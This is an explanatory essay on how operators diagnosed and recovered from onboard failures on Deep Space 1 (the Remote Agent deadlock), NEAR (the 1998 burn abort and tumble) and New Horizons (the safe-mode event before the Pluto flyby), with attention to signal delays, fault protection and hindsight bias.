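Over the next several hours, Remote Agent handled a failure the team had staged. False readings indicated that the camera would not switch off. The software tried several times to turn it off, then made a new plan that left it on. The spacecraft photographed its asteroids, turned to the correct direction for thrusting and started the ion engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The executive had stalled sometime earlier, during the thrusting. Because Remote Agent sent a packet for each significant event, a stalled executive could look idle until a command was due and did not appear.

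Bernard and colleagues quickly narrowed down the explanation using other telemetry. Remote Agent was still running, so it had not crashed. It had not abandoned the plan either, because the executive would then have tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and asked for a new plan. They could also rule out a failure to send just one command. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan in some way they had not anticipated. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger.

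The Deep Space 1 team left Remote Agent running, whereas the pilot of Asiana flight 214 overrode his automation within seconds. Rayman explains that the operators did not want to risk spoiling the diagnosis, so they sent commands to learn more about the software's state before sending any that might change it. They could do this because the executive still accepted simple commands from the ground even though its plan had stalled.

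Ron Garret, who worked on the executive, later described these queries in *LISP in Space*, an interview with Bell. As he remembers it, the team first asked for a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for. The reply showed one process waiting for something that should already have happened. The engineers had to agree on each batch of commands, and several layers of management had to approve it.

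Garret says his memory of the details is fuzzy, and parts of his account conflict with the records from 1999. He remembers the spacecraft being 150 million miles away, twice the actual distance, with a round-trip delay of an hour. He also remembers the team freeing the stalled software so the test could continue, but according to the 1999 accounts, the team stopped it. His description of the first query fits the eventual diagnosis, but it is less certain than the facts the team recorded at the time.

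JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the software more credit than the technical accounts do. It describes Remote Agent as able to diagnose its own problems and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying that the software provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. In the technical accounts, the software reported its state and people worked out what had gone wrong.

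The team sent the command to halt the experiment at 4:10 that afternoon, according to a JPL status report in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). That was 9 hours 10 minutes after the first sign of trouble. A signal could have traveled to the spacecraft and back about 40 times in that time, so distance accounted for little of the delay. Halting the experiment shut down Remote Agent and erased the live state of its stalled processes, so the team had to collect any diagnostic information it needed from them first.

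The team could wait because several safeguards protected the spacecraft. A single command could disable Remote Agent completely. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* adds that the spacecraft's own fault protection would shut Remote Agent down if it failed to resolve a fault quickly enough. When the executive started the engine, it also issued a backup command to stop it, and this command eventually turned the engine off. If the spacecraft had been running down its battery, the operators might have had to halt the software immediately and lose the evidence.

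### How two threads blocked each other

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause, a deadlock between two threads in the executive. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. These two took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other before continuing.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code with its names changed. Before going to sleep, the first thread checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived while it was busy. If the counter had gone up, the thread carried on. If not, it slept until the next signal. The program failed when events happened in this order:

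1. The first thread checked the counter and found no new signal.
2. Before it went to sleep, the second thread sent a signal and the counter went up.
3. The first thread did not check again. It went to sleep and waited for a signal that had already come.
4. The second thread waited for a reply that only the first thread could send.

Each thread then waited indefinitely for the other. The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. Putting the check and the wait inside one would have prevented the problem.

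Ordinary testing often misses such errors because the tester does not control the exact order in which threads run. The bug did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed, but it appeared in flight within a day.

Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive. The group used a model checker, which works through all the possible orders of events in a simplified version of the code. But the group was evaluating the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive. After that evaluation ended, the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

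After the failure, the same group tried to find the bug without help from the flight team. It received the source code on Friday, 21 May. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious-looking lines, and others built a model from them. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. It helped that the group knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and that several members recognized the pattern from 1997. But the group worked from the code without seeing the spacecraft's telemetry, so its result is useful confirmation of the flight team's diagnosis.

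Garret also remembers a formal proof that deadlocks were impossible. By his account, the executive's programming language guaranteed this as long as programmers used only its own constructs, but one programmer had used a lower-level function instead, so the proof did not cover the code running on the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues, however, describe formal checks on only part of the executive, which found five errors.

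### A new scenario without the patch

The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, it also designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30 percent of its objectives. At a Wednesday meeting, project managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it had not been tested enough.

Flying with a known bug can be less risky than patching it, because a patch changes software that has already passed its tests and may introduce another error that only more testing can reveal. The team had managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test computers. The project had set aside just that week for Remote Agent, so there was no time to test the patch properly.

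The team had faced the same choice repeatedly that year. From January, a board of senior team members had reviewed every proposed change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep the tested code and design the scenario to avoid the bug. The six-hour scenario was also new, but it ran the existing code with a different set of goals, as the planner was designed to allow.

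The project also judged, from experience with the ground computers, that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. This reasoning is shaky. Muscettola told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If conditions in flight were the same, those runs would suggest a chance of no more than about 1 in 1,000 per run, at 95 percent confidence, and the team would have been very unlucky to meet the bug on its first attempt in space. It seems at least as likely that events on board were timed differently, making the deadlock more probable. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the operating environment.

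The decision was still reasonable because it did not depend only on that estimate. The team now knew what the deadlock looked like and had tested a procedure for achieving most of the remaining objectives if it recurred. The team could also still shut down Remote Agent with one command. But a faulty patch might have caused a problem that nobody recognized or had prepared for.

### A confirmation that did not arrive

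The six-hour run began on Friday morning, and the deadlock did not recur. Remote Agent responded correctly to three more staged failures: an electronics unit that needed resetting, a faulty sensor and a thruster stuck closed. A problem that the team had not staged also occurred.

When the executive began the ion engine's start-up, it received no confirmation that the engine had carried out one of the preparatory commands. Rayman reports that the engine had behaved correctly. The confirmation was lost in the software between the engine and Remote Agent, so the diagnosis module's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The executive stopped the start-up and continued with the rest of the plan.

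The executive responded correctly to the information it had. The team lost a period of thrusting because of the mismatch, but Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week, so the project could still count all its test objectives as complete. The same mismatch could have been serious during a maneuver that had to happen at a particular time.

The telemetry showed at once that a message had either not been sent or not been received, but by February 2000 the team still did not know why. The team had known before the flight that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Bernard and colleagues say that repeating the readings periodically would have avoided the problem, because a later message would have corrected the estimate, but they had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

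One ground display had a similar weakness. It showed the plan's progress by adding up successive messages from the spacecraft, but its designers had not allowed for missing packets. During the experiment it sometimes showed the plan in the wrong state, so an operator who relied on it could have been surprised by something that had not happened. Another display listed the packets individually and marked gaps in their numbering, so operators could check whether an apparent departure from the plan was only a lost message.

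## NEAR in 1998: reconstructing 27 hours of silence

The messages missing from Deep Space 1 left small gaps in an otherwise good record. Five months earlier, operators had lost contact with NEAR, another NASA spacecraft, for 27 hours. When they regained contact, its detailed record of what had happened was gone.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland built the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft and was flying it to the asteroid Eros. Eros was moving faster than NEAR, so the spacecraft had to speed up in a series of burns. The first and largest, on Sunday, 20 December 1998, was meant to run the main engine for 15 minutes and add 650 meters per second. The engine stopped within a second of starting, and 37 seconds later the signal disappeared.

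A review board of eight engineers spent most of 1999 trying to work out why NEAR went silent. Its final report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), fully explains the engine's shutdown and gives a good account of the next 47 minutes, but the board could not explain why the trouble then continued for hours.

### What the operators saw

NEAR was about 372 million kilometers from Earth, so its signal took 20 minutes 42 seconds to arrive. APL had booked several of the Deep Space Network's large antennas to follow the burn. Navigators at JPL watched the Doppler shift, a change in the signal's frequency that shows how fast the spacecraft is moving toward or away from Earth.

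For 200 seconds the Doppler shift in NEAR's radio signal changed slowly, as planned, while small thrusters pushed the spacecraft forward to settle the liquid oxidizer over its tank outlets. The main engine should then have made the shift change much faster, but the plot of the shift went flat for 37 seconds, and then the signal disappeared.

About two hours later the navigators faxed APL a more detailed plot, in which the last few points strayed from the flat line. They concluded that these points were real and that NEAR might have begun to turn, according to *NEAR Mission Design* by Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar. This was the only evidence anyone on Earth had of the episode while it was happening.

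The team's first guess was good. A status note from that Sunday, in CNEOS's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), records that the operators expected to find NEAR in safe mode after an aborted burn. But they did not know that it was tumbling or losing fuel (Worth, *Cutting It Fine In Deep Space*, 1999). If NEAR had switched off its transmitter to save power, its software would turn the transmitter back on after 24 hours. The team could only hope that this was the reason for the silence, according to NASA's history of the mission, *Low-Cost Innovation in Spaceflight* (2023).

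NEAR's operators sent commands once every three hours, according to The Independent. The interval matches the spacecraft's lowest safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun and turns slowly, sweeping a fan-shaped antenna beam past Earth every three hours. At 7:30 p.m. on Monday the network picked up a weak signal, and half an hour later it confirmed that the signal was NEAR's. The team then had to wait about three hours for the next sweep, when it would have ten minutes to get a command through and keep the antenna pointed at Earth.

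The telemetry that followed showed that NEAR had used 29 of its roughly 165 kilograms of fuel. A backup computer was controlling its pointing, the voltage had at some point dropped well below normal, and the recorders had lost their data. But the craft was now steady and facing the Sun with a full battery.

### A low limit and a missing command

NEAR normally turned itself with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up, the spacecraft turns the other way. The wheels could absorb only a limited amount of angular momentum, so when the total got too high, the software fired thrusters to remove the excess, a procedure called a momentum dump. During a main-engine burn, the software steered with the larger thrusters instead of the wheels.

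The software also monitored the burn for sideways acceleration, which could mean the engine was pushing in the wrong direction. It took 100 readings a second, averaged them four at a time, and stopped the engine if an average exceeded 0.10 meters per second squared. The main engine always starts with a jolt. On NEAR the jolt bent the structure joining the engine module to the rest of the craft, and the accelerometers registered a sideways acceleration probably above 0.15. The engine was working normally, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the limit was too low.

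NEAR carried a script of stored commands that should have kept an aborted burn from becoming serious, but the script lacked the command to return steering from the thrusters to the reaction wheels. The software therefore used the large thrusters to begin a 19-degree turn toward the Sun, at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds the script cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over by default but could not stop the turn in time, and NEAR swung past the Sun.

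When the solar panels failed to face the Sun within five minutes, an onboard rule put NEAR into a lower safe mode. The software had also found that the momentum was too high and had begun a 30-minute warm-up of the thrusters to dump it. About seven minutes into the warm-up, an unrelated error restarted the timer. The software counted a wheel at its maximum speed as stationary, so the total momentum briefly seemed safe.

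The first dump began almost 38 minutes after the abort and lasted 285 seconds. The thrusters still had power for a few seconds after it ended, which would have been harmless if the software had gone back to steering with the wheels. But the script had left the software set to steer with thrusters, and NEAR had turned away from the Sun during the dump, so the software fired them to turn the spacecraft back. This added enough momentum to trigger a second dump immediately.

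Another rule limited dumps to 300 seconds, to stop a faulty computer from wasting fuel. The software's limit was 270 seconds, but starting and finishing a dump took extra time, so even a normal one could reach 300 seconds. The second dump exceeded that limit, and the rule switched control of the spacecraft's pointing to the backup attitude computer. Starting this computer restored the default settings, including steering by reaction wheels, which undid the effect of the missing command.

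The trouble should have ended there, but NEAR kept dumping momentum. The rule switched between the two computers every five minutes until it reached the number of switches its designers allowed. It then stopped limiting the dumps, and the longest one after that lasted more than 1,000 seconds. The battery ran down because the panels often faced away from the Sun. Just under an hour after the abort, a low-voltage trip turned off equipment to save power, including the recorders, which needed power to keep their data.

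The table gives the sequence, with times in hours, minutes and seconds after the abort, and the main evidence for each event.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Main engine stops | Doppler shift, seen live |
| 0:00:37 | Earth loses the signal | Seen live |
| about 0:05 | NEAR drops to a lower safe mode | Stored records |
| about 0:10 to 0:37 | Craft probably steady and facing the Sun | Simulation; no data against it |
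| 0:37:52 | First dump begins | Stored records |
| about 0:42:37 | Dump ends and thrusters add momentum again | Stored records for the end; simulation for the firing |
| 0:42:53 | Second dump begins | Stored records |
| about 0:48 | Backup attitude computer takes control | Stored records |
| 0:50:20 | Momentum passes the top of its scale | Stored maximum value |
| 0:59:24 | Low-voltage trip; recorders lose their data | Stored records |
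| 1:21 to 3:02 | No dumps | Stored records |
| 6:09:46 | Voltage reaches its lowest point | Stored minimum value |
| 8:31 | Last of 15 dumps begins | Stored records |

Only the first two rows were visible from Earth at the time, and both reached the operators more than 20 minutes late.

### Whether a reply could have helped

The operators saw the engine stop at T + 20 min 42 s, where T is the moment of the abort. If they had replied instantly, their command would have taken just as long to travel back, reaching the spacecraft at T + 41 min 24 s. By then the first dump would have been running for three and a half minutes, and the second would have been 89 seconds away.

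In principle, this was early enough to help. The harmful thruster firing came at the end of the first dump, at about T + 42 min 37 s, so a command to restore the reaction wheels would have arrived 73 seconds before it. But in those 73 seconds the operators would have had to notice the problem, trace it to one missing command in a script, and write and send the correction. Their only evidence was a flat line on a plot, and by the end of that time the signal had disappeared too.

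NEAR probably could not have received the command anyway. Its antenna had turned away from Earth 37 seconds after the abort, and its omnidirectional antennas were useful only much closer to Earth. By the time controllers saw the engine stop, the spacecraft had been out of contact for 20 minutes 5 seconds.

Even with a perfect link, the operators could not have saved the recordings by responding to the dumps. A signal reporting the first dump would have reached Earth at T + 58 min 34 s, 50 seconds before the recorders lost power, and a reply would have arrived 20 minutes too late. The actual wait for contact (W in the earlier delay formula) was about 27 hours, so the light time hardly mattered. When the signal returned, the last dump had been over for about 18 hours.

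NEAR had to recover without help. The project manager, Thomas Coughlin, credited the fan-beam antenna and the onboard controls with saving the craft. Hoffman and colleagues found that the software did everything its designers had intended and kept the battery from draining completely, but they think it may have prolonged the trouble. They call it a clear design flaw that the software did not prevent the kind of fuel loss it was there to prevent. The fuel reserve mattered at least as much. Dunham and colleagues estimate that if NEAR had used another 15 kilograms of fuel, it could never have reached orbit around Eros.

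### Rebuilding the timeline from fragments

The first reconstruction misplaced the low-voltage trip by about 55 minutes. A 22 December report in SpaceDaily's *NEAR Sends Back Images of Eros* (1998) puts the trip about four minutes after the burn, but the board later placed it at 59 minutes. The board also calculated that even under the worst assumptions, a fully charged battery would have needed at least nine minutes to run down enough to cause the trip, which counts against the earlier figure.

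Because the recorders were blank, the investigators had to rely on the onboard processors' memories. These held partial lists of the commands and protective rules that had run, and the highest and lowest values of selected measurements, with the time of each. An APL group supporting the board took about six weeks to turn these fragments into a timeline.

The processors recorded the lowest voltage, 24.3 volts, at T + 6 h 10 min. The battery must therefore have stopped draining at about that time, so the panels must have been mostly facing the Sun from then on. No direct record of where the craft was pointing survived from those hours.

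The investigators used three pieces of evidence to show that NEAR had tumbled. All three gyroscopes, which measure how fast the craft is turning, were in a coarse mode that they enter when the rate exceeds about 11 degrees per second. A stored maximum showed that the craft's momentum had exceeded the measurable range. Independent tracking from Earth showed that NEAR's speed had changed by only 12 meters per second, although the lost fuel could have changed it by about 96. Tumbling would explain the difference, because the thrusters would have pushed in many directions and largely cancelled one another out.

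These inferences are less reliable because many of the records behind them were poor. Each stored minimum or maximum covered one byte, which often contained several unrelated status flags. The attitude computers set their measurements to zero whenever they started, so many of the minimum values were meaningless.

The operators also lost evidence. They had not cleared important buffers before the burn, so older entries took up some of the space, and after the burn the operators overwrote some command memories. They never copied the memory of one suspect flight computer, and its contents were lost when it restarted by itself two months later. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the team had no plan for recovering from an anomaly, although NEAR had already entered safe mode several times on its way to Eros.

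To test the timeline, the investigators ran 128 simulations over seven months, most of them on a ground simulator with copies of all six flight processors running the actual flight code. At one point they listed eight "mysteries", some of which the simulations helped resolve. In one of these, the first dump came after about 37 minutes, although the warm-up should have taken 30. When the simulator reproduced the wheel-speed error, the warm-up timer restarted about seven minutes in, consistent with the records.

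The board could be sure about the acceleration limit and the missing command because it could check the stored settings and read the script. Every abort that the investigators simulated with that script went badly wrong. The board's account of the next 47 minutes is partly inference, but the stored event times and the simulations agree well. The later tumbling is also an inference, though a strong one. The investigators could not work out what had made the spacecraft spin so fast.

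### Why the later dumps stayed unexplained

In simulation, NEAR always settled down soon after the switch to the backup computer, unless the investigators introduced another fault. To find out what had been different in flight, the board drew up a fault tree, a diagram that branches from an unwanted event into all its possible causes. Here the event was the repeated dumping of momentum, which could have happened because the momentum really was too high, a sensor wrongly reported that it was, or something had gone wrong in a computer.

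Sloshing liquid might have kept the momentum high. The oxidizer tanks were about half full, close to the worst case for sloshing, and had no internal barrier to keep the liquid still. The simulator modeled the liquid as pendulums, and the engineers chose some of the values more or less by intuition. In these simulations, sloshing made the momentum dumps less efficient, but with realistic values it never produced the rapid spin that the gyroscopes registered. Hoffman and colleagues could not rule out that sloshing contributed.

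A leaking thruster could also have kept adding momentum. But each thruster had two valves in series, so both would have had to stick open and then close again by themselves. Nobody saw any sign of a leak before or after the episode, and in the simulations the software always handled leaks of realistic size.

Noisy gyroscopes were the most promising explanation. In their coarse mode they give much less precise readings, and software that overestimates the spin will keep firing thrusters to remove momentum that is not there. The investigators could reproduce the repeated momentum dumps, but only by forcing the simulated gyroscopes into the coarse mode by hand and making them seven to ten times noisier than NEAR's were after recovery. The simulated spacecraft then kept dumping momentum until somebody turned the noise down, whereas NEAR had stopped for more than an hour, started again, stopped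 for another two hours and finally recovered. The board knew of nothing that would make the noise rise and fall like that.

A test on a real gyroscope might have settled this, but APL had never bought a spare. The manufacturer put together a similar unit late in the investigation and could lend it for only a few days. The manufacturer had no turntable available to spin the unit, so the engineers could not find out whether the noise increased with the rate of turn.

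A small team of software experts inspected the flight code. At about 80,000 lines, the code was too long for a complete review, so the team concentrated on the parts that the timeline and simulations had made suspect. It found 17 errors in settings and code. Several could have slowed the recovery or wasted fuel, but in simulation none of them accounted for the 15 dumps. The board found no evidence of a hardware failure either.

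The simulator was therefore missing something, and without the recordings nobody could tell what. The investigators needed the recorded thruster firings and gyroscope readings to check whether NEAR was really spinning fast during each dump. Instead, they had to judge each candidate cause by whether it could reproduce a rough outline of events, which several partial causes acting together might also reproduce.

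In *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, Santo (2002) writes that the small thrusters were noticeably less efficient for the rest of the mission, probably because they had sometimes fired cold while the craft was tumbling. The board had thought the thrusters were undamaged, since a test during the next burn showed no harm. Santo, the mission's system engineer, also confirms that the board never found a satisfactory explanation of the events.

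### The burn on 3 January

The NEAR team could not wait a year for the board, because every delay limited the choice of return dates. After the spacecraft flew past Eros on 23 December, the two separated at almost a kilometer per second, or about 80,000 kilometers a day.

Before the failure, the team had prepared backup burns, including one for the next day. The board thinks NEAR could probably have used one of them and reached orbit in January if the abort script had been correct. Once the team regained contact, NEAR had to burn by 26 December to return in early 1999, but the team could not be ready in time. A burn by 30 December would have allowed a return that summer, but the team let this date pass too because it wanted more time to prevent a second failure. It chose 3 January, which meant reaching Eros in February 2000.

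The engineers had found the cause of the abort within two days of regaining contact, and the remedy was to raise the limit on sideways acceleration. Everything they could not explain had happened after the abort. If the engine kept running, those events would not recur, so the engineers could fly the burn without understanding them.

The plan's higher limit does not protect against an abort for another reason, such as a real engine fault, and it makes the software slower to react if the engine does push sideways. The board would have preferred software that ignored the accelerometers, or at least allowed higher readings, only during the brief jolt at ignition. It also warned that NEAR could not survive a repeat of the December events. Its report, ten months after the burn, still recommended that a team write and test a safer abort script.

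Even so, the team's decision seems right. The team had a specific cause that matched the flight data and a remedy aimed at it. Waiting for a full explanation would have used fuel and time, and none was ever found. The engine ran for 24 minutes on 3 January and added 932 meters per second. NEAR had about a third of the fuel it would have had after a successful first burn, just enough for the original mission. It entered orbit around Eros on 14 February 2000.

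The operators handled two later problems in a similar way. When a flight computer restarted for no known reason in February 1999, they ran NEAR on the other one, with an older version of the software, while the code inspectors looked for the cause. A year later, shortly before NEAR reached Eros, the team turned a sensor unit off and on again to prepare for a burn. The unit's gyroscopes gave false readings as it started, which triggered another unplanned momentum dump and sent NEAR into safe mode. The engineers never learned the cause, but they had seen the problem only when they restarted the unit, so they left it on for the rest of the mission.

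In both cases, the team could easily avoid the conditions in which the trouble had appeared. It also used the extra year to improve how it planned and checked commands. *NEAR Shoemaker Spacecraft Mission Operations* (Holdridge, 2002) reports that none of the 25 orbit corrections at Eros aborted. NEAR was luckier than the Mars orbiter MAVEN, which also seems to have been spinning when its operators lost contact.

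### The warning from 1997

NEAR had fired its main engine once before, on 3 July 1997, for nearly 11 minutes. The accelerometers recorded a sideways spike at ignition then too, but it stayed below the limit and the burn went well. The team could not explain the spike and, according to Santo, took it for a measurement error. Santo calls it "merely luck" that the spike did not abort the 1997 burn.

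Hoffman and colleagues criticize the team for missing the significance of the spike and for not seeing that it would matter more as NEAR used up fuel and became lighter. The criticism is persuasive when the two burns are compared, but engineers looking at the 1997 data did not have the later abort to compare it with.

Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of an unfamiliar episode, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that a particular outcome had occurred, naming a different one to each group. People in these groups tended to rate the outcome they were given as more likely than people who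 were given none did. Learning the outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their answers still showed the effect. Telling investigators to ignore what they know is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The result about relevance fits the 1997 spike especially well. The spike became the most important measurement of the 1997 burn only after the abort. At the time, it was one of many oddities on a working spacecraft. The star tracker sometimes lost stars for no known reason, and a radio receiver had drifted off its frequency, but neither problem had done any harm. The unit that contained the accelerometers was the first of its kind to fly in space. It had failed to meet its specifications before launch, and the team had already had to filter unexpected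 noise from it, so it was reasonable to guess that the spike was a measurement error.

The fuel NEAR had used since 1997 may not be enough to explain the abort. By Santo's figure, the spacecraft was 10 percent heavier in 1997, so an equally strong jolt would have caused about 10 percent more acceleration in 1998. If the 1998 reading was 0.15 meters per second squared, the same jolt in 1997 would have given about 0.136, still well over the limit of 0.10. So if the limit was the same for both burns, something besides weight must have made the second reading higher. An engineer who corrected the 1997 spike for the lost fuel would have predicted an abort only if the spike was already within about 10 percent of the limit.

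Judgments made before the burn are a better guide to what people could have foreseen. In November 1998, after looking for weaknesses in the plans, an outside board led by JPL declared NEAR "well on its way to a successful rendezvous". It raised ten concerns, and APL responded to all of them. This shows that experienced people could examine the mission five weeks before the failure and feel confident, though it does not prove that they saw the 1997 data.

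Even allowing for hindsight bias, the team had good reason to re-examine the unexplained reading from the engine's only previous firing, because the mission depended on the coming burn. It had even stronger reason to test the abort script, which was missing a command. NEAR carried the script because burns sometimes abort, so it needed testing whether or not anyone expected it to run. The operators had tested the planned burn on the simulator but had not simulated an abort. The version of the script for the 1997 burn had contained the missing command, and nobody could establish when or why it had disappeared.

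According to NASA's history, more simulation would not necessarily have revealed either error. That seems fair for the acceleration limit, since a simulator would have shown the problem only if it reproduced the way NEAR bent at ignition. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that a simulation before the burn would have uncovered the script error, and they have better evidence, because every abort they simulated exposed it. But the investigators knew they were looking for a fault. The operators found the simulator hard to use and often ignored its strange results, because the simulator itself had caused most of them. If they had run an abort in early December and seen the simulated spacecraft lose control, they might well have blamed the simulator.

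## New Horizons in 2015 and Voyager 1 in 2024: responding across hours and days

On 4 July 2015 the Applied Physics Laboratory, which had lost contact with NEAR in 1998, lost contact with New Horizons. The spacecraft had been flying for nine and a half years and was ten days from Pluto, which no spacecraft had visited before. It could not stop or turn back, so the team had only one chance at the flyby. In October 2024 the operators of Voyager 1 also found their spacecraft's signal missing. Voyager 1 was about five times as far away as New Horizons had been, but its operators had no flyby to prepare for. Unlike NEAR's operators, who could do nothing useful until the episode was over, both teams could still affect what happened next by sending commands from Earth.

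### Two jobs for one processor

The New Horizons team had put all the commands for the flyby into a single sequence, the core load, which was to run from 7 to 16 July. The team wanted a copy in the permanent memory of both the main command computer and its backup, and loaded the backup on 3 July. Bowman (2023), who was the mission operations manager, gives the times of the next day's events in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*. At 4:21 a.m. Eastern time on 4 July, the ground began sending the core load to the main computer. At 1:10 p.m., after the signal's round trip, controllers saw that the commands were arriving, but at 1:54 p.m. they lost the spacecraft's signal.

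The main computer was compressing earlier data to free recorder space for the flyby while also writing the core load to permanent memory, and the processor could not keep up with both. When the onboard fault protection could no longer detect the main computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, it switched control to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode, spinning five times a minute with no command sequence running.

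NASA concluded that the cause was a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the commands, not a hardware or software failure. The compression ran from commands already stored on board, while the core load came from Earth. Either job alone would have been harmless. As in many cockpit surprises, the automation worked as designed in a situation its operators had not foreseen.

### Predicting when the signal would return

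Most losses of signal come from a problem at the ground station, Bowman explains in *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, a Nautilus excerpt from a book by Alan Stern, the mission's leader, and David Grinspoon. So the controllers first asked the station in Australia to check its equipment. The equipment was working, so the problem had to be on the spacecraft. Some of the team wondered whether New Horizons had hit something, though a collision was very unlikely so far from Pluto.

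The last telemetry showed the computer doing two demanding jobs just before the signal stopped, which suggested that an overload was a better explanation. Brian Bauer, the engineer who had programmed the onboard recovery procedure, reasoned that an overload would have made the craft restart on its backup computer. If so, a signal from the backup computer would reach Earth in 60 to 90 minutes. The signal arrived after 77 minutes.

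Such a specific correct prediction is strong evidence that the backup computer had taken over. It is weaker evidence of an overload, since other failures of the main computer would have caused the same switch. The engineers needed the new telemetry to determine the cause. While they waited for the signal, they had also made plans in case Bauer was wrong.

The table shows, in Eastern time, when events happened on board and when the team learned of them. It assumes a one-way light time of 4 hours 24 minutes, half the round trip that Bowman gives for Pluto.

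| Event | On board | Known on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Core load starts to arrive | 4 July, 8:46 a.m. | 4 July, 1:10 p.m. |
| Signal stops | 4 July, 9:30 a.m. | 4 July, 1:54 p.m. |
| Signal returns from the backup side | 4 July, 10:47 a.m. | 4 July, 3:11 p.m. |
| First recovery commands arrive | 5 July, 8:04 a.m. | 5 July, about 12:30 p.m. |
| Main computer back in control | 5 July, 10:19 p.m. | 6 July, 2:43 a.m. |
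| Core load starts to run | 7 July, 8:00 a.m. | 7 July, 12:24 p.m. |
| Closest approach to Pluto | 14 July, 7:50 a.m. | 14 July, 8:53 p.m. |

By the time the controllers saw the signal stop, the backup had already been transmitting for more than three hours. Nothing they did during the 77 minutes could have affected the switch, because even an immediate command would not have arrived until 6:18 that evening.

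The first recovery commands took effect about 22 and a half hours after the spacecraft stopped sending its signal. Signal travel time accounted for less than 40 percent of that delay, and the team spent most of the rest planning the recovery and preparing commands overnight.

### Three round trips

An anomaly review board, the mission's formal meeting for dealing with unexpected problems, convened at 4 p.m. on 4 July. Unlike NEAR's team, which had no plan for recovering from an anomaly, the New Horizons team had a procedure it had used several times during the flight. Bowman reports that the team followed it without exception.

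Bowman asked Stern whether her team should also try to rescue the observations scheduled for the next three days. Stern told her to save only the flyby. He did not consult the other scientists because he thought the operators needed a clear instruction.

At that point, 64 hours remained until the core load was due to start on board. That was enough for seven round trips if nobody needed time to prepare a command or study a reply. With time set aside to write and test each procedure, the team could fit in four. It planned to use three and keep the fourth as margin.

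The first set of commands, sent at 3:40 a.m. on 5 July, began bringing the craft out of safe mode and restored normal communications. This raised the data rate about a hundredfold, so the team could complete the remaining steps in the time available. The second set returned control to the main computer, which the team had never done in flight. The third restored the precise pointing control needed for taking pictures and prepared the spacecraft's memory for the flyby.

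According to Nautilus, the team had to return to the main computer to run the core load as written. Bowman describes the return more as a preference, explaining that the main computer was healthy, the team had years of experience with it, and the backup received commands with a different radio polarization. The difference matters because the team was undoing a protective action the spacecraft had taken itself. The team could do so with some confidence because it knew what had overloaded the processor and did not plan to run those two jobs together again.

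The team tested every procedure on a ground simulator before sending it. Most missions have one full simulator, but the New Horizons team had built a second in 2008, partly from leftover parts, and now used both. Stern and Grinspoon think the recovery would have taken days longer with only one. They say the work ended on the morning of 7 July with four hours to spare, whereas Bowman's timeline puts the last steps at about 9:30 a.m. on 6 July.

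### What the team gave up

The team lost 30, or about 6 percent, of the 496 observations it had planned for the period from 4 July to the end of the close flyby. Stern listed them at a press briefing recorded in Lakdawalla's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015). They included 16 images from the long-range camera, three of them for navigation, and four attempts to detect an atmosphere from a distance at which the instrument's team did not expect to see anything.

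A count of observations overstates the loss, because the spacecraft would take its best measurements from about a hundred times closer. Stern put the loss at far less than 1 percent when weighted by scientific value (Tobin, 2015, *Mission to Pluto hits a speed bump, but resumes its stride*). Stern had made the decision himself, but a group under the flyby planner, Leslie Young, also checked the lost observations one by one and found that a later observation would do the same job better in every case except a final search for small moons.

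The canceled search for new moons needed a wide view of the space around Pluto, which the craft would lose as it got closer. It would have been several times more sensitive than the previous search. The earlier images revealed no new moons, and nobody knows whether the canceled search would have found any.

The team also restarted the interrupted compression. Stern and Grinspoon write that this saved all 63 images involved, but Bowman reports that part of one set of observations was permanently lost.

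### Encounter mode

If the main computer had failed in the same way a few days later, the spacecraft would have responded differently, because from 7 July it was due to be in encounter mode, in which the fault protection tries to keep the command sequence running. Rogers and Flanigan explained the difference before the flyby in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. After a processor reset during the cruise to Pluto, the software would suspend the sequence and wait in safe mode for commands from Earth. After the same reset in encounter mode, it would continue the observations using the copy of the sequence in permanent memory.

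Glen Fountain, the project manager, said at the briefing that a restart in encounter mode would take about seven minutes and that the craft would then rejoin the timeline. The planners had scheduled the most important observations more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that a restart during one attempt would not spoil the next.

At closest approach, waiting for help from Earth would have been useless. New Horizons was traveling at about 50,000 kilometers an hour, so if it had stopped working there and signaled Earth, by the time the fastest possible reply arrived it would have been some 440,000 kilometers past Pluto, farther than the Moon is from Earth.

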